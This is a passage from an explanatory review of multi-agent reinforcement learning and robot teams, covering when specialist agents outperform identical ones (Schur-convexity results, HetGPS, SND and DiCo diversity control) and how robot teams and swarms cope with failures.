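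Now let a task's score be the sum of the efforts on it. Two agents who each split their time evenly put a total effort of 1 into each task, and so do two specialists. Both teams earn 1, so the gain is zero. If the team's reward is also a sum, it is 2 however the agents divide their effort.

### Concentrated and evenly spread effort

The two examples differ in whether a task goes better when one agent does most of the work. Mathematicians compare how concentrated two lists of numbers are by majorisation. Sort each list from largest to smallest. List x majorises list y if the two have the same total and, for every k, the k largest entries of x add up to at least as much as the k largest entries of y:

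x₁ + … + x_k ≥ y₁ + … + y_k

So (1, 0) majorises (0.7, 0.3), which majorises (0.5, 0.5). A function f is Schur-convex if f(x) ≥ f(y) whenever x majorises y, and Schur-concave if f(x) ≤ f(y). Either property is strict if, for such x and y, the two values are equal only when x is a reordering of y. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the sum is both, because it doesn't depend on how the total is divided. A score that adds up some function g of each agent's effort is Schur-convex if g is convex and Schur-concave if g is concave. Squaring is convex, so one agent's full effort scores 1² = 1 while two half efforts score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The square root is concave, so one full effort still scores 1 but two half efforts score about 1.41.

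Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is positive if every inner function is strictly Schur-convex, the reward strictly increases with every task's score, and the best plan for identical agents spreads effort over at least two tasks. The proof reassigns the effort in that plan. Suppose three identical agents each give two thirds of their effort to task 1 and one third to task 2. The totals are 2 and 1, so two agents can work full-time on task 1 and the third on task 2. Each task then gets the same effort from fewer agents, which raises its score and therefore the reward.

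The condition about spreading effort is needed because identical agents who all work full-time on one task have no divided effort to concentrate. For example, suppose the score on each task is the sum of two agents' squared efforts, and the team's reward is the sum of the scores. Identical agents who both choose task 1 earn 1² + 1² = 2, and no plan earns more. If the team instead adds up the square roots of the scores, which gives diminishing returns on each task, identical agents earn √2 ≈ 1.41 however they divide their time, and specialists earn 2.

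If the inner functions are Schur-concave, the gain is zero whatever the outer function is. If every agent in a mixed team switches to the team's average effort on each task, the total effort on each task stays the same but is spread more evenly, so no task's score falls. Identical agents can therefore match any mixed team.

The gain is also zero if the outer function is strictly Schur-convex, provided the task scores always add up to the same constant and a task that nobody works on scores zero. The team then does best when one task has the entire score, which identical agents can achieve by all working on that task.

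Specialists therefore do best when the inner function favours concentration and the outer function favours balance. The extreme cases, the minimum and maximum, fail the strictness conditions because each returns only one of its inputs, so Amir and colleagues worked out their gains separately. The table gives the results for two agents and two tasks. The first figure in each cell applies when agents can divide their effort, and the second when each must pick one task.

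| Team's reward | Task score: lowest effort | Task score: mean effort | Task score: highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 |
| Mean task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Highest task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With M tasks and at least M agents, the two positive gains for divisible effort become (M − 1)/M, or 0.9 for ten tasks.

Some gains are larger when each agent must pick one task, because identical agents then all pick the same one and leave the other undone. This assumes that they do not choose at random. If two identical agents each toss a coin, they cover both tasks half the time, and the largest gain in the table falls from 1 to 0.5 on average. Randomness helps less in bigger teams, since four identical agents picking at random among four tasks cover all of them only about 9 per cent of the time.

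Between the extremes, the gain can be small. Softmax functions take a weighted average of the efforts, where a number t sets how heavily the largest efforts count. They give the mean at t = 0 and approach the maximum as t grows. If the outer function is the mean or leans towards the minimum, and there are as many tasks as agents, the gain is at least eᵗ/(eᵗ + N − 1) − 1/N. For two agents, that is 0.23 at t = 1 and 0.49 at t = 5.

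### Learning agents

These results concern the best possible plans, which a team learning by trial and error may not find. Amir and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train some teams with one shared network and others with a separate network for each agent, then compared the teams' rewards.

The simplest test was a game with one move and nothing to observe, in which four agents chose among four tasks. When each agent had to pick a single task, the learned gains equalled the predicted ones, including a gain of 1 for the reward that scores each task by the highest effort any agent puts into it and then takes the lowest of those scores. When agents could divide their effort, the learned gains were 0.69 and 0.72 in the two cases where the predicted gain was 0.75.

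The other tests used simulated bodies that had to move. In goal capture, an agent's effort on a goal depended on how close it was to that goal compared with the other goals. In tag, two chasers pursued two programmed escapees among obstacles, and a chaser's effort on an escapee was 0 until it caught that escapee and 1 afterwards. In football, two agents had to deal with a ball and a programmed opponent. Besides the reward under study, they earned rewards for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the opponent away from it.

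| Game | Highest effort, lowest score | Highest effort, mean score | Mean effort, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal capture | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Tag | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | −0.02 ± 0.06 |
| Football | 1.76 ± 0.72 | 1.18 ± 0.11 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |

The figures are mean gains and standard deviations over repeated training runs. The sizes of the gains are not comparable between games, but the averages match the theory, which predicts a gain in the first two columns and none in the last. The evidence is weakest for tag with the mean score, where the runs varied so much that the average is weak evidence. In goal capture, the agents with a shared network headed for the midpoint between the goals, which is the 0.5 solution of the worked example, while those with separate networks went to one goal each.

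Amir and colleagues also reversed the procedure and searched for environments that favour mixed teams. Their algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), lets a shared-network team and a separate-network team act in the same simulated environment and measures the difference in what they earn. It then adjusts the environment's settings, θ, in the direction that increases the difference:

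θ ← θ + α ∇θ [G(π_het) − G(π_hom)]

Here G is a team's total reward and α is the step size. The teams train further in the adjusted environment, and the cycle repeats. Changing the plus sign to a minus makes the algorithm search for environments where mixed teams have no advantage. HetGPS needs a simulator that it can compute gradients through, and it increased training time by about 25 per cent.

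In goal capture, HetGPS started with both softmax functions set to plain means, then moved the inner one towards the maximum and the outer one towards the minimum, as the theory predicts. It did the same when it started from the opposite arrangement. This is good evidence for the theory but a modest test of the algorithm, because HetGPS searched over only two numbers and the best direction for each was already known. HetGPS would be more useful for settings that the theory does not cover, such as the position of obstacles.

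### What a shared policy can observe

The agents in goal capture could see the goals but not each other. When Amir and colleagues gave them a sensor that detects nearby agents, the gain from using separate networks shrank as the sensor's range grew. With enough range, agents sharing one network learned to go to different goals, and separate networks no longer helped. Potter's two shepherds had spread out in the same way.

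The theorems therefore concern the value of agents acting differently at a given moment. Agents need separate policies to do this only when they cannot tell from their observations who should do what. If the reward passes the curvature test, a designer could build specialists, or keep a single policy and give the agents better sensors or let them communicate.

### What the theorems leave out

The calculation assumes that every agent works. In the example with two agents and two tasks, if one specialist breaks down and the other carries on as before, one task scores nothing and the reward falls from 1 to 0. If one of two identical agents breaks down, the other still gives half its effort to each task, and the reward stays at 0.5. If each agent fails independently with probability p, specialists earn (1 − p)² on average and identical agents earn 0.5(1 − p²). Specialists therefore earn more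 on average when p is below one third, which covers most realistic cases, but a designer who cares about the worst case would choose identical agents.

When the best plan is for every agent to do the same thing, agents with separate networks can also learn it more slowly, because each has to discover it separately. In the one-move game with eight agents and eight tasks, one reward of this kind had a theoretical gain of zero, but after 12 million steps the separate networks scored 0.75 lower than the shared one. Amir and colleagues report that longer training closes the gap.

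The theorems also apply only when the agents are equally able. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five ways in which learning agents can differ: in what they observe, how the world affects them, how they affect it, what they are rewarded for, and how they decide. The theorems deal only with differences in how agents decide. They do not apply to a drone working with a ground robot, because the two are not symmetric.

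Amir and colleagues leave open how the gain depends on the way the world responds to the agents' actions. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, show that this response can matter a good deal. They trained pairs of agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. They base their prediction of specialization on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much extra processors speed up a job when parts of it cannot run in parallel. Suppose cooking takes 40 per cent of the time and there is one pot. A second cook who makes whole soups can halve the other 60 per cent but not the cooking, so the pair works 1/(0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 1.43 times as fast as one cook. With a second pot, the pair works twice as fast as one cook and has less reason to specialize.

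Across 3,200 kitchens, pairs specialised more where this predicted speed-up was lower, with a correlation of −0.49. In a smaller experiment with kitchen size held fixed, the correlation was −0.67. All the pairs earned a shared reward for delivering soup, so the curvature of the reward alone would not explain why they divided the work differently depending on the number of pots and the width of the passages. But Mieczkowski and colleagues measured what the agents learned, which was not always what worked best. In larger state spaces, agents tended to specialise even where two generalists should have been faster.

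### Reading foraging and soccer through the test

Amir and colleagues did not analyse Balch's experiments, so applying their test here is an interpretation. In foraging, the team's score was the number of objects delivered. If two robots looking for red objects deliver about twice as many as one, their contributions add, and the gain from using specialists should be zero. That fits the success of Balch's uniform teams.

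A different foraging game, which Amir and colleagues do analyse, seems to contradict this. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid choose which food item to stand on. If one agent is enough to collect an item, a second adds nothing, so the score is the highest effort and mixed teams outperform identical ones. With four agents, ten items and a reward equal to the share of items collected, the gain in a single step is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. The results differ because a task in level-based foraging is one item at one moment, whereas the additive reading of Balch's experiment treats all the red objects over a whole trial as one task. Over a trial, robots in different places see different objects nearby, so a single policy can send them to different ones.

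A mixed team can also outperform a team of identical agents when the score is additive. Kaminka and Douchan model the swarm's reward as the sum of the items its members collect, and their mixed swarms still did better in crowded conditions. Robots in a crowd slow each other down, so the number of items collected does not rise in proportion to their effort. Before applying the test, a designer would have to check whether doubling the effort doubles the number of items collected.

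Soccer needs even more interpretation, because goal difference is also a simple total and does not show how attack and defence produce goals. It seems reasonable to treat them as two tasks. One player at the ball probably achieves most of what four would, and a strong attack helps little if the goal is undefended. Soccer is therefore close to the case where the highest effort counts within each task and the lowest score counts across tasks. Specialists gain most in that case, and Balch's mixed teams did win. Four players with the same policy also had little basis for acting differently, since they observed only whether they were behind the ball, and Balch shows them bunching as they move towards it.

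Both readings were made after the results were known, and someone who expected the opposite outcomes could probably have found functions that fit them. A fairer test would measure how much a second robot adds to a job that one robot is already doing, use that to predict which kind of team will win, and only then train the teams.

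## Simulated soccer and a narrowing passage: learning and adapting to change

Balch's soccer players chose among three ready-made skills. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained players that had to learn how to move as well as when to attack or defend. They also changed a task partway through training to see which teams could adjust. Most researchers would train such teams with one shared network, mainly because it takes fewer resources.

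### What a shared network saves

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which a team learns by trial and error, usually relies on simulation, which takes a lot of computing. A shared network makes better use of each simulated time step because, in a team of five, it learns from all five players' experience, while a separate network learns only from its own player's. A team with separate networks therefore has to learn a skill that every player needs, such as dribbling, five times. Separate networks also take more memory, because the number of adjustable weights grows in proportion to the number of agents, as Shaw (2023) notes in *Evaluating Benefits of Heterogeneity in Constrained Multi-Agent Learning*.

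Separate policies require even more learning when agents communicate. If two players with the same policy swap places, they swap actions and the team has nothing new to learn, but if they have separate policies, the swap creates a new situation. Five players can fill five positions in 5! = 120 ways, and in the worst case the team has to learn a response to each.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compared agents with separate networks to agents sharing one network in a navigation task where all the agents had to reach the same goal. The agents with separate networks ended up behaving almost identically to one another and received as much reward as those sharing one, but needed noticeably more training.

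Sharing a network can also slow learning. In a task from Bettini and colleagues' 2023 work on multi-robot learning, two identical robots start at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one. Each has to reach the other's end, so one must wait in a recess in the middle while the other passes. Separate networks solved this in about 20 training iterations of 200 attempts each, or 4,000 attempts. The shared network took around 300 iterations, or 60,000 attempts, because it had to learn to use something in the robots' observations to determine which one should wait.

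*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another drawback of sharing a network. While a team is learning, each agent's teammates keep changing their behaviour, so an action that worked earlier may stop working. This instability affects a shared network through every agent at once.

### Measuring and setting diversity

A designer who wants something between one network and five needs a way to measure how much the agents differ. Unlike the policies Balch measured, the policies here give a probability distribution over continuous actions, such as how hard to push in each direction. The agent draws its action from that distribution.

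System Neural Diversity (SND) compares these distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the distance is

W₂ = √[(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]

SND is the average of this distance over all pairs of agents and over a set O of observations, collected while the team carries out its task:

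SND = [2 / (n(n − 1)|O|)] Σ W₂(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)), summed over all pairs i < j and all o in O.

SND compares how the two agents in a pair would act given the same observation, so two robots that act differently only because they see different things have an SND of zero.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok illustrate SND with a rowing boat. Four agents, two on each side, have to turn the boat to a given heading, and the same push turns it in opposite directions depending on the side. The best plan is for one side to push forwards (+1) and the other backwards (−1), both with full force. The distance between the actions of two agents is then 2 if they are on opposite sides and 0 if they are on the same side. Four of the six pairs are on opposite sides, so SND = (4 × 2 + 2 × 0)/6 ≈ 1.33.

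Because SND is an average over pairs of agents, teams with different structures can have the same score. If four players in a team of five are identical and the fifth differs from each of them by 1, four of the ten pairs differ by 1 and the SND is 0.4. A team in which every pair differs by 0.4 has the same SND. Adding agents that duplicate existing specialists can also lower the score. In a navigation task with two goals, SND fell from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight, as more agents headed for each goal, while Balch's measure rose from 1.49 to 1.91. A low SND can therefore come from a nearly uniform team or from a mixed team with many backups for its specialists.

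Diversity Control (DiCo), which Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) introduced in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets the SND to a chosen value. Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all agents share, π_h, and an individual deviation, π_{h,i}, which the method scales up or down:

πᵢ(o) = π_h(o) + (SND_des / SND_dev) π_{h,i}(o)

SND_des is the diversity the designer wants, and SND_dev is the current diversity of the unscaled deviations. Suppose that for every observation the shared part of a two-agent team outputs a push of 0.3, and the individual deviations are +0.1 and −0.3. These are 0.4 apart, so SND_dev = 0.4. If the designer wants 0.2, the method halves the deviations to +0.05 and −0.15, and the agents push with 0.35 and 0.15, which are 0.2 apart. If the designer wants 0, both push with 0.3 and the team is homogeneous.

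The shared part can learn common skills from every agent's experience, while the deviations make the agents behave differently. Because the target applies to the average over observations, the agents can act alike most of the time and differ sharply in the few situations where differences matter.

Earlier methods encouraged diversity by adding a reward for being different, which changes the agents' objective. DiCo leaves the reward unchanged, but it forces the agents to differ by the chosen amount whether or not that helps. In the boat task, teams with diversity set to 1.33 got the highest reward and learned faster than unconstrained teams with separate networks. Teams set to 0.5 or 2 did worse. In most tasks, the designer can't calculate the right value beforehand and has to try several or set only a minimum.

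### Five-a-side soccer

The soccer players in the 2024 study trained first on a field with no opponents and then against a scripted team. The researchers adjusted the scripted team's speed, decisions and precision as training went on. The players shared a reward of 100 for scoring a goal, a penalty of 100 for conceding one, and a smaller reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. A match ended at the first goal or after 500 steps, or 50 simulated seconds. In one version the players could move the ball only by running into it, and in the other they could also turn and kick.

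The researchers rated each team by the share of matches in which it scored minus the share in which its opponents did. In five-a-side soccer without kicking, teams with controlled diversity averaged about 1, so they scored in nearly every match. Uniform teams averaged 0.75, so they scored in between 75 and 87.5 per cent of matches, depending on how many ended without a goal.

When players could kick the ball, the teams with controlled diversity again did best. The teams with unconstrained separate policies failed to learn the game, and their players became extremely different from one another and never benefited from shared skills. Leaving agents free to differ is therefore a poor way to give them a useful amount of difference, at least with the 150 million time steps of training these teams had.

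Some of the mixed teams developed a goalkeeper, a player that learned to stay in its own goal and intercept attacks. When the researchers fed its network the other players' observations, it still chose to head for the goal. The uniform teams bunched around the ball, much as Balch's four forwards did. Players pushing together could be hard to stop, but once they lost the ball, nobody was behind them to defend.

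The uniform players could observe the ball, their opponents and their teammates. In the goal-capture task of the previous section, seeing teammates was enough for a shared policy to spread the agents out, but here it was not. Bettini and colleagues attribute this to the reward for moving the ball, which draws every player towards it. Uniform teams might have played better with a different reward.

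Results from a game of tag suggest that controlled diversity works partly by making agents try less obvious strategies. Two chasers with unconstrained separate policies settled at an SND of 0.3 and earned about as much reward as a uniform pair, because both pairs just ran at their target. When the researchers set the SND to 0.6, the chasers earned almost twice as much, using tactics such as one following the target around an obstacle while the other cut it off.

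In another task, four agents started at a crossroads with food at the end of each corridor. They could see only their immediate surroundings, so they all started with the same observation, and a shared policy sent them all the same way. Giving each agent a number helped, but teams with numbered agents still earned less reward and learned more slowly than teams with high enforced diversity. Only the teams with high enforced diversity found all four pieces of food, including the one at the end of the longest corridor.

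The soccer comparison favoured the mixed teams in one respect, because the researchers tried several diversity settings for them. In two-a-side soccer without kicking, 0.2 worked well, while 0.1 was too low and 0.5 too high. Picking the best of several settings gives a team an advantage over a rival with only one, particularly when each setting has just three training runs.

### Ten thousand matches

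Bettini and colleagues then played their best uniform five-a-side team against their best mixed one. Both had scored about 1 against the scripted opponents, although the average across uniform training runs was only 0.75. The two teams had not met in training. The mixed team won 50.6 per cent of 10,000 matches.

The other 49.4 per cent includes draws as well as defeats, since many matches could have ended without a goal. With no draws, the result would be 50.6 to 49.4, which is almost even. If a third of the matches had been draws, the mixed team would have won about three times as often as it lost. The mixed team also had more possession and spent more time in its opponents' half, which suggests a real advantage. The researchers think its players coped better with an unfamiliar opponent because they had met more varied situations in training. But all 10,000 matches were between the same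 two trained teams, so they compare those two precisely but are much weaker evidence of what another pair of training runs would produce.

In a separate experiment, the players had different bodies: a big, slow goalie, average defenders, and small, fast attackers. Mixed teams learned roles that suited these bodies, and the larger the physical difference between two players, the more their behaviour differed. The uniform policy had learned to infer each player's role from its starting position. When the researchers lined the players up in random order, the mixed team kept its roles, but the uniform team used the same strategy for every player, whatever the player's body.

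### The narrowing passage

In the Dynamic Passage task, two agents of different sizes, joined by a rigid bar, have to pass through two gaps in a wall to reach a goal on the other side. At first, either agent could fit through either gap. Partway through training, the researchers narrowed one gap so that the larger agent no longer fitted. They later widened it and then narrowed it again while training continued.

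| Training iterations | Gaps | Separate policies | Shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Both wide | Learn the task and behave almost alike | Learns the task |
| 100–700 | One narrow | Drop to about 50 per cent success, then recover as the agents diverge | Drops to about 50 per cent and never learns to assign the gaps |
| 700–900 | Both wide | Succeed, and still differ | Succeeds |
| From 900 | One narrow | Keep succeeding | Drops again |

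The drop to about half makes sense because the agents start in random order, so the larger agent should line up with the wider gap about half the time. The team with separate policies learned to send the larger agent to the wider gap whatever the starting order.

Between iterations 700 and 900, the two teams earned the same reward, and only the SND showed a difference. The agents with separate policies still chose particular gaps, although either gap would now work. Bettini and colleagues call this "latent resilience", meaning that a team learns a skill during a disturbance and retains it when the skill no longer affects the reward. The team therefore already had the solution when the gap narrowed again.

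An earlier experiment in *System Neural Diversity* followed the same pattern. Two agents had to travel north together, and one could shield the other from a headwind. The wind blew from iteration 100 to 400, stopped, and returned at iteration 600. The agents with separate policies learned to put the shielding agent in front, kept that formation while there was no wind, and earned the maximum reward as soon as the wind returned.

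In both experiments, keeping the skill barely affected the team's performance. If the shielding formation had slowed the agents in calm weather, further training would probably have removed it. A high SND also shows only that agents differ, so a designer would still have to bring back the disturbance to learn whether the difference is useful.

The passage experiment is weak evidence that mixed teams adapt quickly. Each iteration contained 60,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, so 100 iterations represent about a week of continuous practice, and iterations 100 to 700 represent about six weeks. A simulator can run through this much faster, but a real team that met a blocked passage could not practise for days before crossing it. The second narrowing caused no drop in performance, which shows robustness rather than adaptation, since the team did not have to change its behaviour.

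The shared policy was also at a disadvantage here because the agents could not observe their own size or the size of the gaps, so it had no input showing which agent was larger. Separate policies avoided this problem because each network always controlled the same body and could learn from its collisions. Adding each agent's size or an identifying number to the observations might have let the shared policy solve the task too. The result shows that separate policies can make up for missing information, which is useful when a designer does not know in advance which differences will matter.

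The researchers also did not remove an agent. The team could succeed only with both members present, and Bettini, Shankar and Prorok themselves warn that highly specialised agents cannot swap roles, so a team without backups may suffer when one fails. The next section looks at such failures.

### Two real robots in a corridor

The 2023 study tested the corridor task first in simulation and then on a pair of wheeled robots. In simulation, both the shared policy and the separate policies completed all ten test runs within 15 seconds. On the real robots, the separate policies did as well as in simulation, but the shared policy finished only five of its ten runs within the 60 seconds allowed.

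The shared policy failed because it had to rely on the robots' velocities to decide which one should wait. Their positions mirrored each other, but their velocities showed whether each was heading towards the middle or away from it. Delays and differences between the real robots made the velocity estimates noisy. A small error could reverse the decision, so the robots kept switching which one gave way near the recesses. With separate policies, the roles did not depend on a measurement.

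Bettini and colleagues found the same weakness when they added noise in simulation. In the corridor, the shared policy failed at very low noise levels, while the separate policies still finished about 20 per cent of runs at high noise levels. In another task, two identical robots carried an unevenly loaded bar through a gap. Both kinds of team learned to do this without noise. With moderate noise during training, the separate policies succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time and the shared policy less than 40 per cent.

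These failures are of one kind of shared policy, which has no memory and has to work out each robot's role afresh at every moment. The real-robot test did not include a shared policy that took each robot's number as input, or one with a memory of which robot had already begun to give way. But in the boat task, numbered agents with a shared policy did worse than the best mixed teams, probably because a single network had to switch between opposite actions when only the number changed.

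### A wider test of parameter sharing

Most of the evidence so far comes from one research group and from tasks that it designed to study diversity. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead studied how ordinary training choices affect teams under disturbance. They trained teams on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids, and varied 15 training settings, including parameter sharing, one at a time. They tested each of the 3,060 trained teams under 27 conditions, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

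They measured robustness as the reward a team earned while a disturbance lasted. To measure resilience, they started the team in the state a disturbance had left it in, removed the disturbance, and recorded how much reward the team earned from there. The policy stayed fixed throughout, so this kind of recovery requires no further training, unlike the recovery in Dynamic Passage.

Parameter sharing often reduced robustness, resilience and ordinary performance, which supports using separate policies. Li and colleagues give two likely reasons. Junctions in a road network and nodes in a power grid need different strategies, which are hard to learn with a shared policy. A shared policy also relies on the other agents following it, so it may perform poorly when a disturbance makes one of them behave differently.

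But in a further analysis of how the settings interact, sharing helped when the agents were alike, and Li and colleagues recommend it in that case. This limits how far the corridor result generalises, because the corridor robots were physically identical and still did better with separate policies. The two findings are compatible if the benefit of sharing depends on whether the agents need different roles at the same moment, as they did in the corridor, and not only on whether their bodies differ. Li and colleagues did not measure how differently their agents behaved, so their results cannot show whether this explanation is right.

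They also found that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not reliably predict robustness to another. Teams that withstood errors in their observations did not necessarily withstand errors in their actions or changes in the environment, and teams that coped with small disturbances to every agent could fail when a larger disturbance affected a single agent. The noise tests with the corridor robots are therefore weak evidence about how such a team would handle a blocked route or a faulty motor.

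Tuning also had large effects. When Li and colleagues picked the best training settings for each task, robustness rose by about 35 per cent on average and resilience by about 60 per cent. Some of the most reliable gains came from choices unrelated to team composition, such as when to stop training. If a mixed team beats a uniform one by a similar margin, it may simply have had more suitable settings, unless the researchers tuned both teams with equal care.

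## Robot teams with few specialists, and what happens when a robot fails

A designer can save money by fitting an expensive sensor to only some of a team's robots. The risk depends on how many robots carry the sensor and how robots fail, because a robot that partly works can harm its team more than one that has failed completely.

### Half the signal sensors

York and colleagues simulated robots that patrol a building and must also find a hidden radio transmitter. The transmitter switches on 400 to 600 seconds into each 2,000-second run. Teams had 6 or 12 robots on one floor plan and 12 or 20 on another. "Patrollers" only patrol, while "searchers" also leave their rounds to look for the transmitter when they detect its signal or a teammate reports it. The researchers tried every number of searchers from none to the whole team, and ran each setup 15 times.

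The researchers measured how long places on the route went unvisited and how long the team took to find the transmitter. Robots that are searching cannot patrol, so the two goals conflict. They looked for the mix of robots that came closest to the best result on both measures, and repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of their data to check how reliable the answer was.

When only the searchers had signal sensors, a search method modelled on the bacterium *E. coli* gave the best balance. In this method, a robot keeps going while the signal gets stronger and turns back when it weakens. The fully equipped team had the best balance in 39 per cent of resamples and the half-equipped team in 37 per cent, a near tie that neither of the other two search methods produced. When robots pooled their readings and moved towards the strongest, the fully equipped team had the best balance in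 69 per cent of resamples. With a hybrid of the two methods, teams with more searchers than patrollers usually did best.

Mixing roles could help even when every robot had a sensor. With the pooling method and a radio range of 2.5 metres, teams of only searchers found the transmitter in 77 per cent of runs, while teams with a minority of patrollers found it in 99 per cent. The patrollers kept moving around the building and carried information to searchers that had lost contact with the rest.

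No robot broke down in these simulations, but the half-equipped teams would probably have coped well with failures. Even the smallest had three searchers. If each robot fails independently with probability 0.1, as in the earlier reliability example, all three fail with probability 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a team's only searcher. The searchers could also patrol, so no job depended on the patrollers alone.

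### A few capable robots or many simple ones

A designer with a fixed budget also has to decide how many robots to divide it among. Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026), in *Split over n resource sharing problem*, analysed this choice for robots that have to cover an area, as floor cleaners do. Their robots are discs, and the budget is the total area of the discs, A, which n identical robots share equally. Each has radius r = √(A/nπ) and sweeps a strip 2r wide. If the robots move at speed v, the team at first covers new ground at the rate

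n × 2r × v = 2v√(An/π)

Four small robots, each with half the radius of one big robot, together sweep a strip twice as wide. If they move as fast as the big robot, they cover ground twice as fast. If speed falls in proportion to radius, they move half as fast and the advantage disappears. If speed falls in proportion to area, they move a quarter as fast and the big robot covers ground twice as fast as they do. Soma and colleagues also tried a rule in which each added robot slows all of them by the same amount. For their settings, the formula gives an optimum of 417 robots, and 500 did best among the group sizes they simulated.

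Smaller, cheaper robots may also break down more often. In another set of simulations, where all robots moved at the same speed, each had a fixed chance of stopping for good at every time step. This chance was 0.1 × (1 − 1/n^α), where n is the number of robots and α sets how quickly the chance rises with n. With α = 0.01, a robot in a group of 1,000 lasted about 150 steps on average. The group of 1,000 stayed ahead of a single robot, but small groups eventually fell behind it. With α = 0.1, a robot in the largest group lasted about 20 steps, and the single robot overtook groups of every size. However, the formula favors the single robot by giving it no chance of failing, whereas a real mission with one robot ends when that robot breaks down.

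All of these teams are homogeneous, so the analysis does not show whether to mix robots, but it does show that a mixed team can beat ten identical robots and still lose to three better ones with the same total cost.

### Losing a specialist underground

A mixed team can lose a whole capability when one robot fails, while a uniform team just gets smaller. Joshi and colleagues point out that a robot with different hardware may still be able to do part of the missing specialist's job. They say this happened in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, where legged robots with other sensors partly made up for the loss of aerial scouts.

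They attribute this to CERBERUS, a team that entered walking, flying and wheeled robots, but the team's own accounts of the competition only loosely support it. The robots had to find objects underground and report the objects' locations, with one human supervisor directing them. *CERBERUS* (2022) covers the first two rounds. In the first, held in a mine in 2019, the two walking robots scored one point in four runs. The team had brought a wheeled rover only to extend the wireless network, but the night before the last run, engineers adapted the rover to map its surroundings and detect objects. When both walking robots got stuck in that run, the supervisor drove the rover by joystick and scored four more points. One flying robot covered 180 metres and returned safely, although the supervisor had set its search area wrongly.

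So one type of robot did make up for another when a rover stood in for legged robots. The team could adapt this way only because engineers had rebuilt the rover overnight.

The final comes closer to what Joshi and colleagues describe. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the team launched a drone with 18 minutes left to explore the upper part of a cave, but it flew up into the space above the starting area, where a safety pilot landed it. Four legged robots found all 23 objects that won the team the competition. The team could evidently win without the drone, but this does not show that the legged robots did the drone's job, because nobody knows what it would have found near the roof of the cave.

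The same run illustrates a risk of using similar robots. The organisers had installed obstacles that could close off a passage after a robot went through. All four legged robots used a routine for retracing their steps that could not handle a changed path, and two of them got stuck. The supervisor freed the one that was still in radio contact, but the other was out of range and stayed stuck until the end. The team had enough legged robots to win anyway, but more obstacles might have trapped more of them.

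Other teams' results are also hard to interpret, because finishing positions depend on each team's software, equipment and supervisor as well as its mix of robots. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) describes a team that finished third in one round although one of its drones crashed and burned. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024), however, cites an analysis of the final that called heterogeneity crucial to team performance.

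One design lesson is to give robots with different bodies overlapping skills. In the early rounds, some CERBERUS robots lacked thermal cameras, which made them less suitable for smoky areas. After the first round, the team used common sensors, perception software and planning methods wherever it could. The rival team CSIRO Data61 described its own approach in the title of a 2021 paper, *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*. Common equipment makes it easier for one robot to replace another, but a flaw in that equipment can disable more robots.

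### Dead robots and anchors

The usual case for redundancy assumes that a broken robot simply drops out. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) checked this assumption for a swarm of identical robots that has to move to a beacon and surround it. Each robot keeps in radio contact with its neighbours and turns back when it is about to lose the group. Winfield and Nembrini used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method of listing every foreseeable fault and working out its consequences. They considered how six faults, each affecting only a few robots, would change five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious ones.

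A total breakdown was the least serious fault, because the other robots drive around a dead robot as an obstacle. The most serious was a motor failure in a robot whose radio still worked. Its neighbours still treated it as a member of the group and tried to stay with it, so it acted as an anchor. All six serious combinations involved this anchoring, three from broken motors and three from a control fault that, in the worst case, would leave the robot stationary.

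Winfield and Nembrini then put both kinds of failure into one formula. Let p₁ be the probability that a robot becomes an anchor and p₆ the probability that it fails completely. The reliability of a swarm of N robots is then

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here (1 − p₁)ᴺ is the chance that there is no anchor, and p₆ᴺ is the chance that every robot is dead. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, reliability is 0.899 for one robot, peaks at about 0.996 for three or four, and drops to 0.905 for a hundred, barely higher than for one.

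This result is more a warning than a prediction, because the formula assumes that one anchor can stop a swarm of any size, while simulations suggested that a swarm can sometimes pull free. The formula also counts a single surviving robot as a working swarm, although one robot cannot surround a target. Winfield and Nembrini attached a "clear health warning" to it and still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust.

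### How reliability falls as a swarm grows

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, were more pessimistic after experiments with ten small wheeled robots. The robots had to travel together to an infra-red beacon, although none could tell where it was. Each could sense only whether the beacon's light reached it or other robots blocked it. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, which made the whole group drift towards the beacon. The effect required at least five robots.

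The researchers disabled one or two robots and timed how long the others took to get clear of them, in ten runs for each kind of failure.

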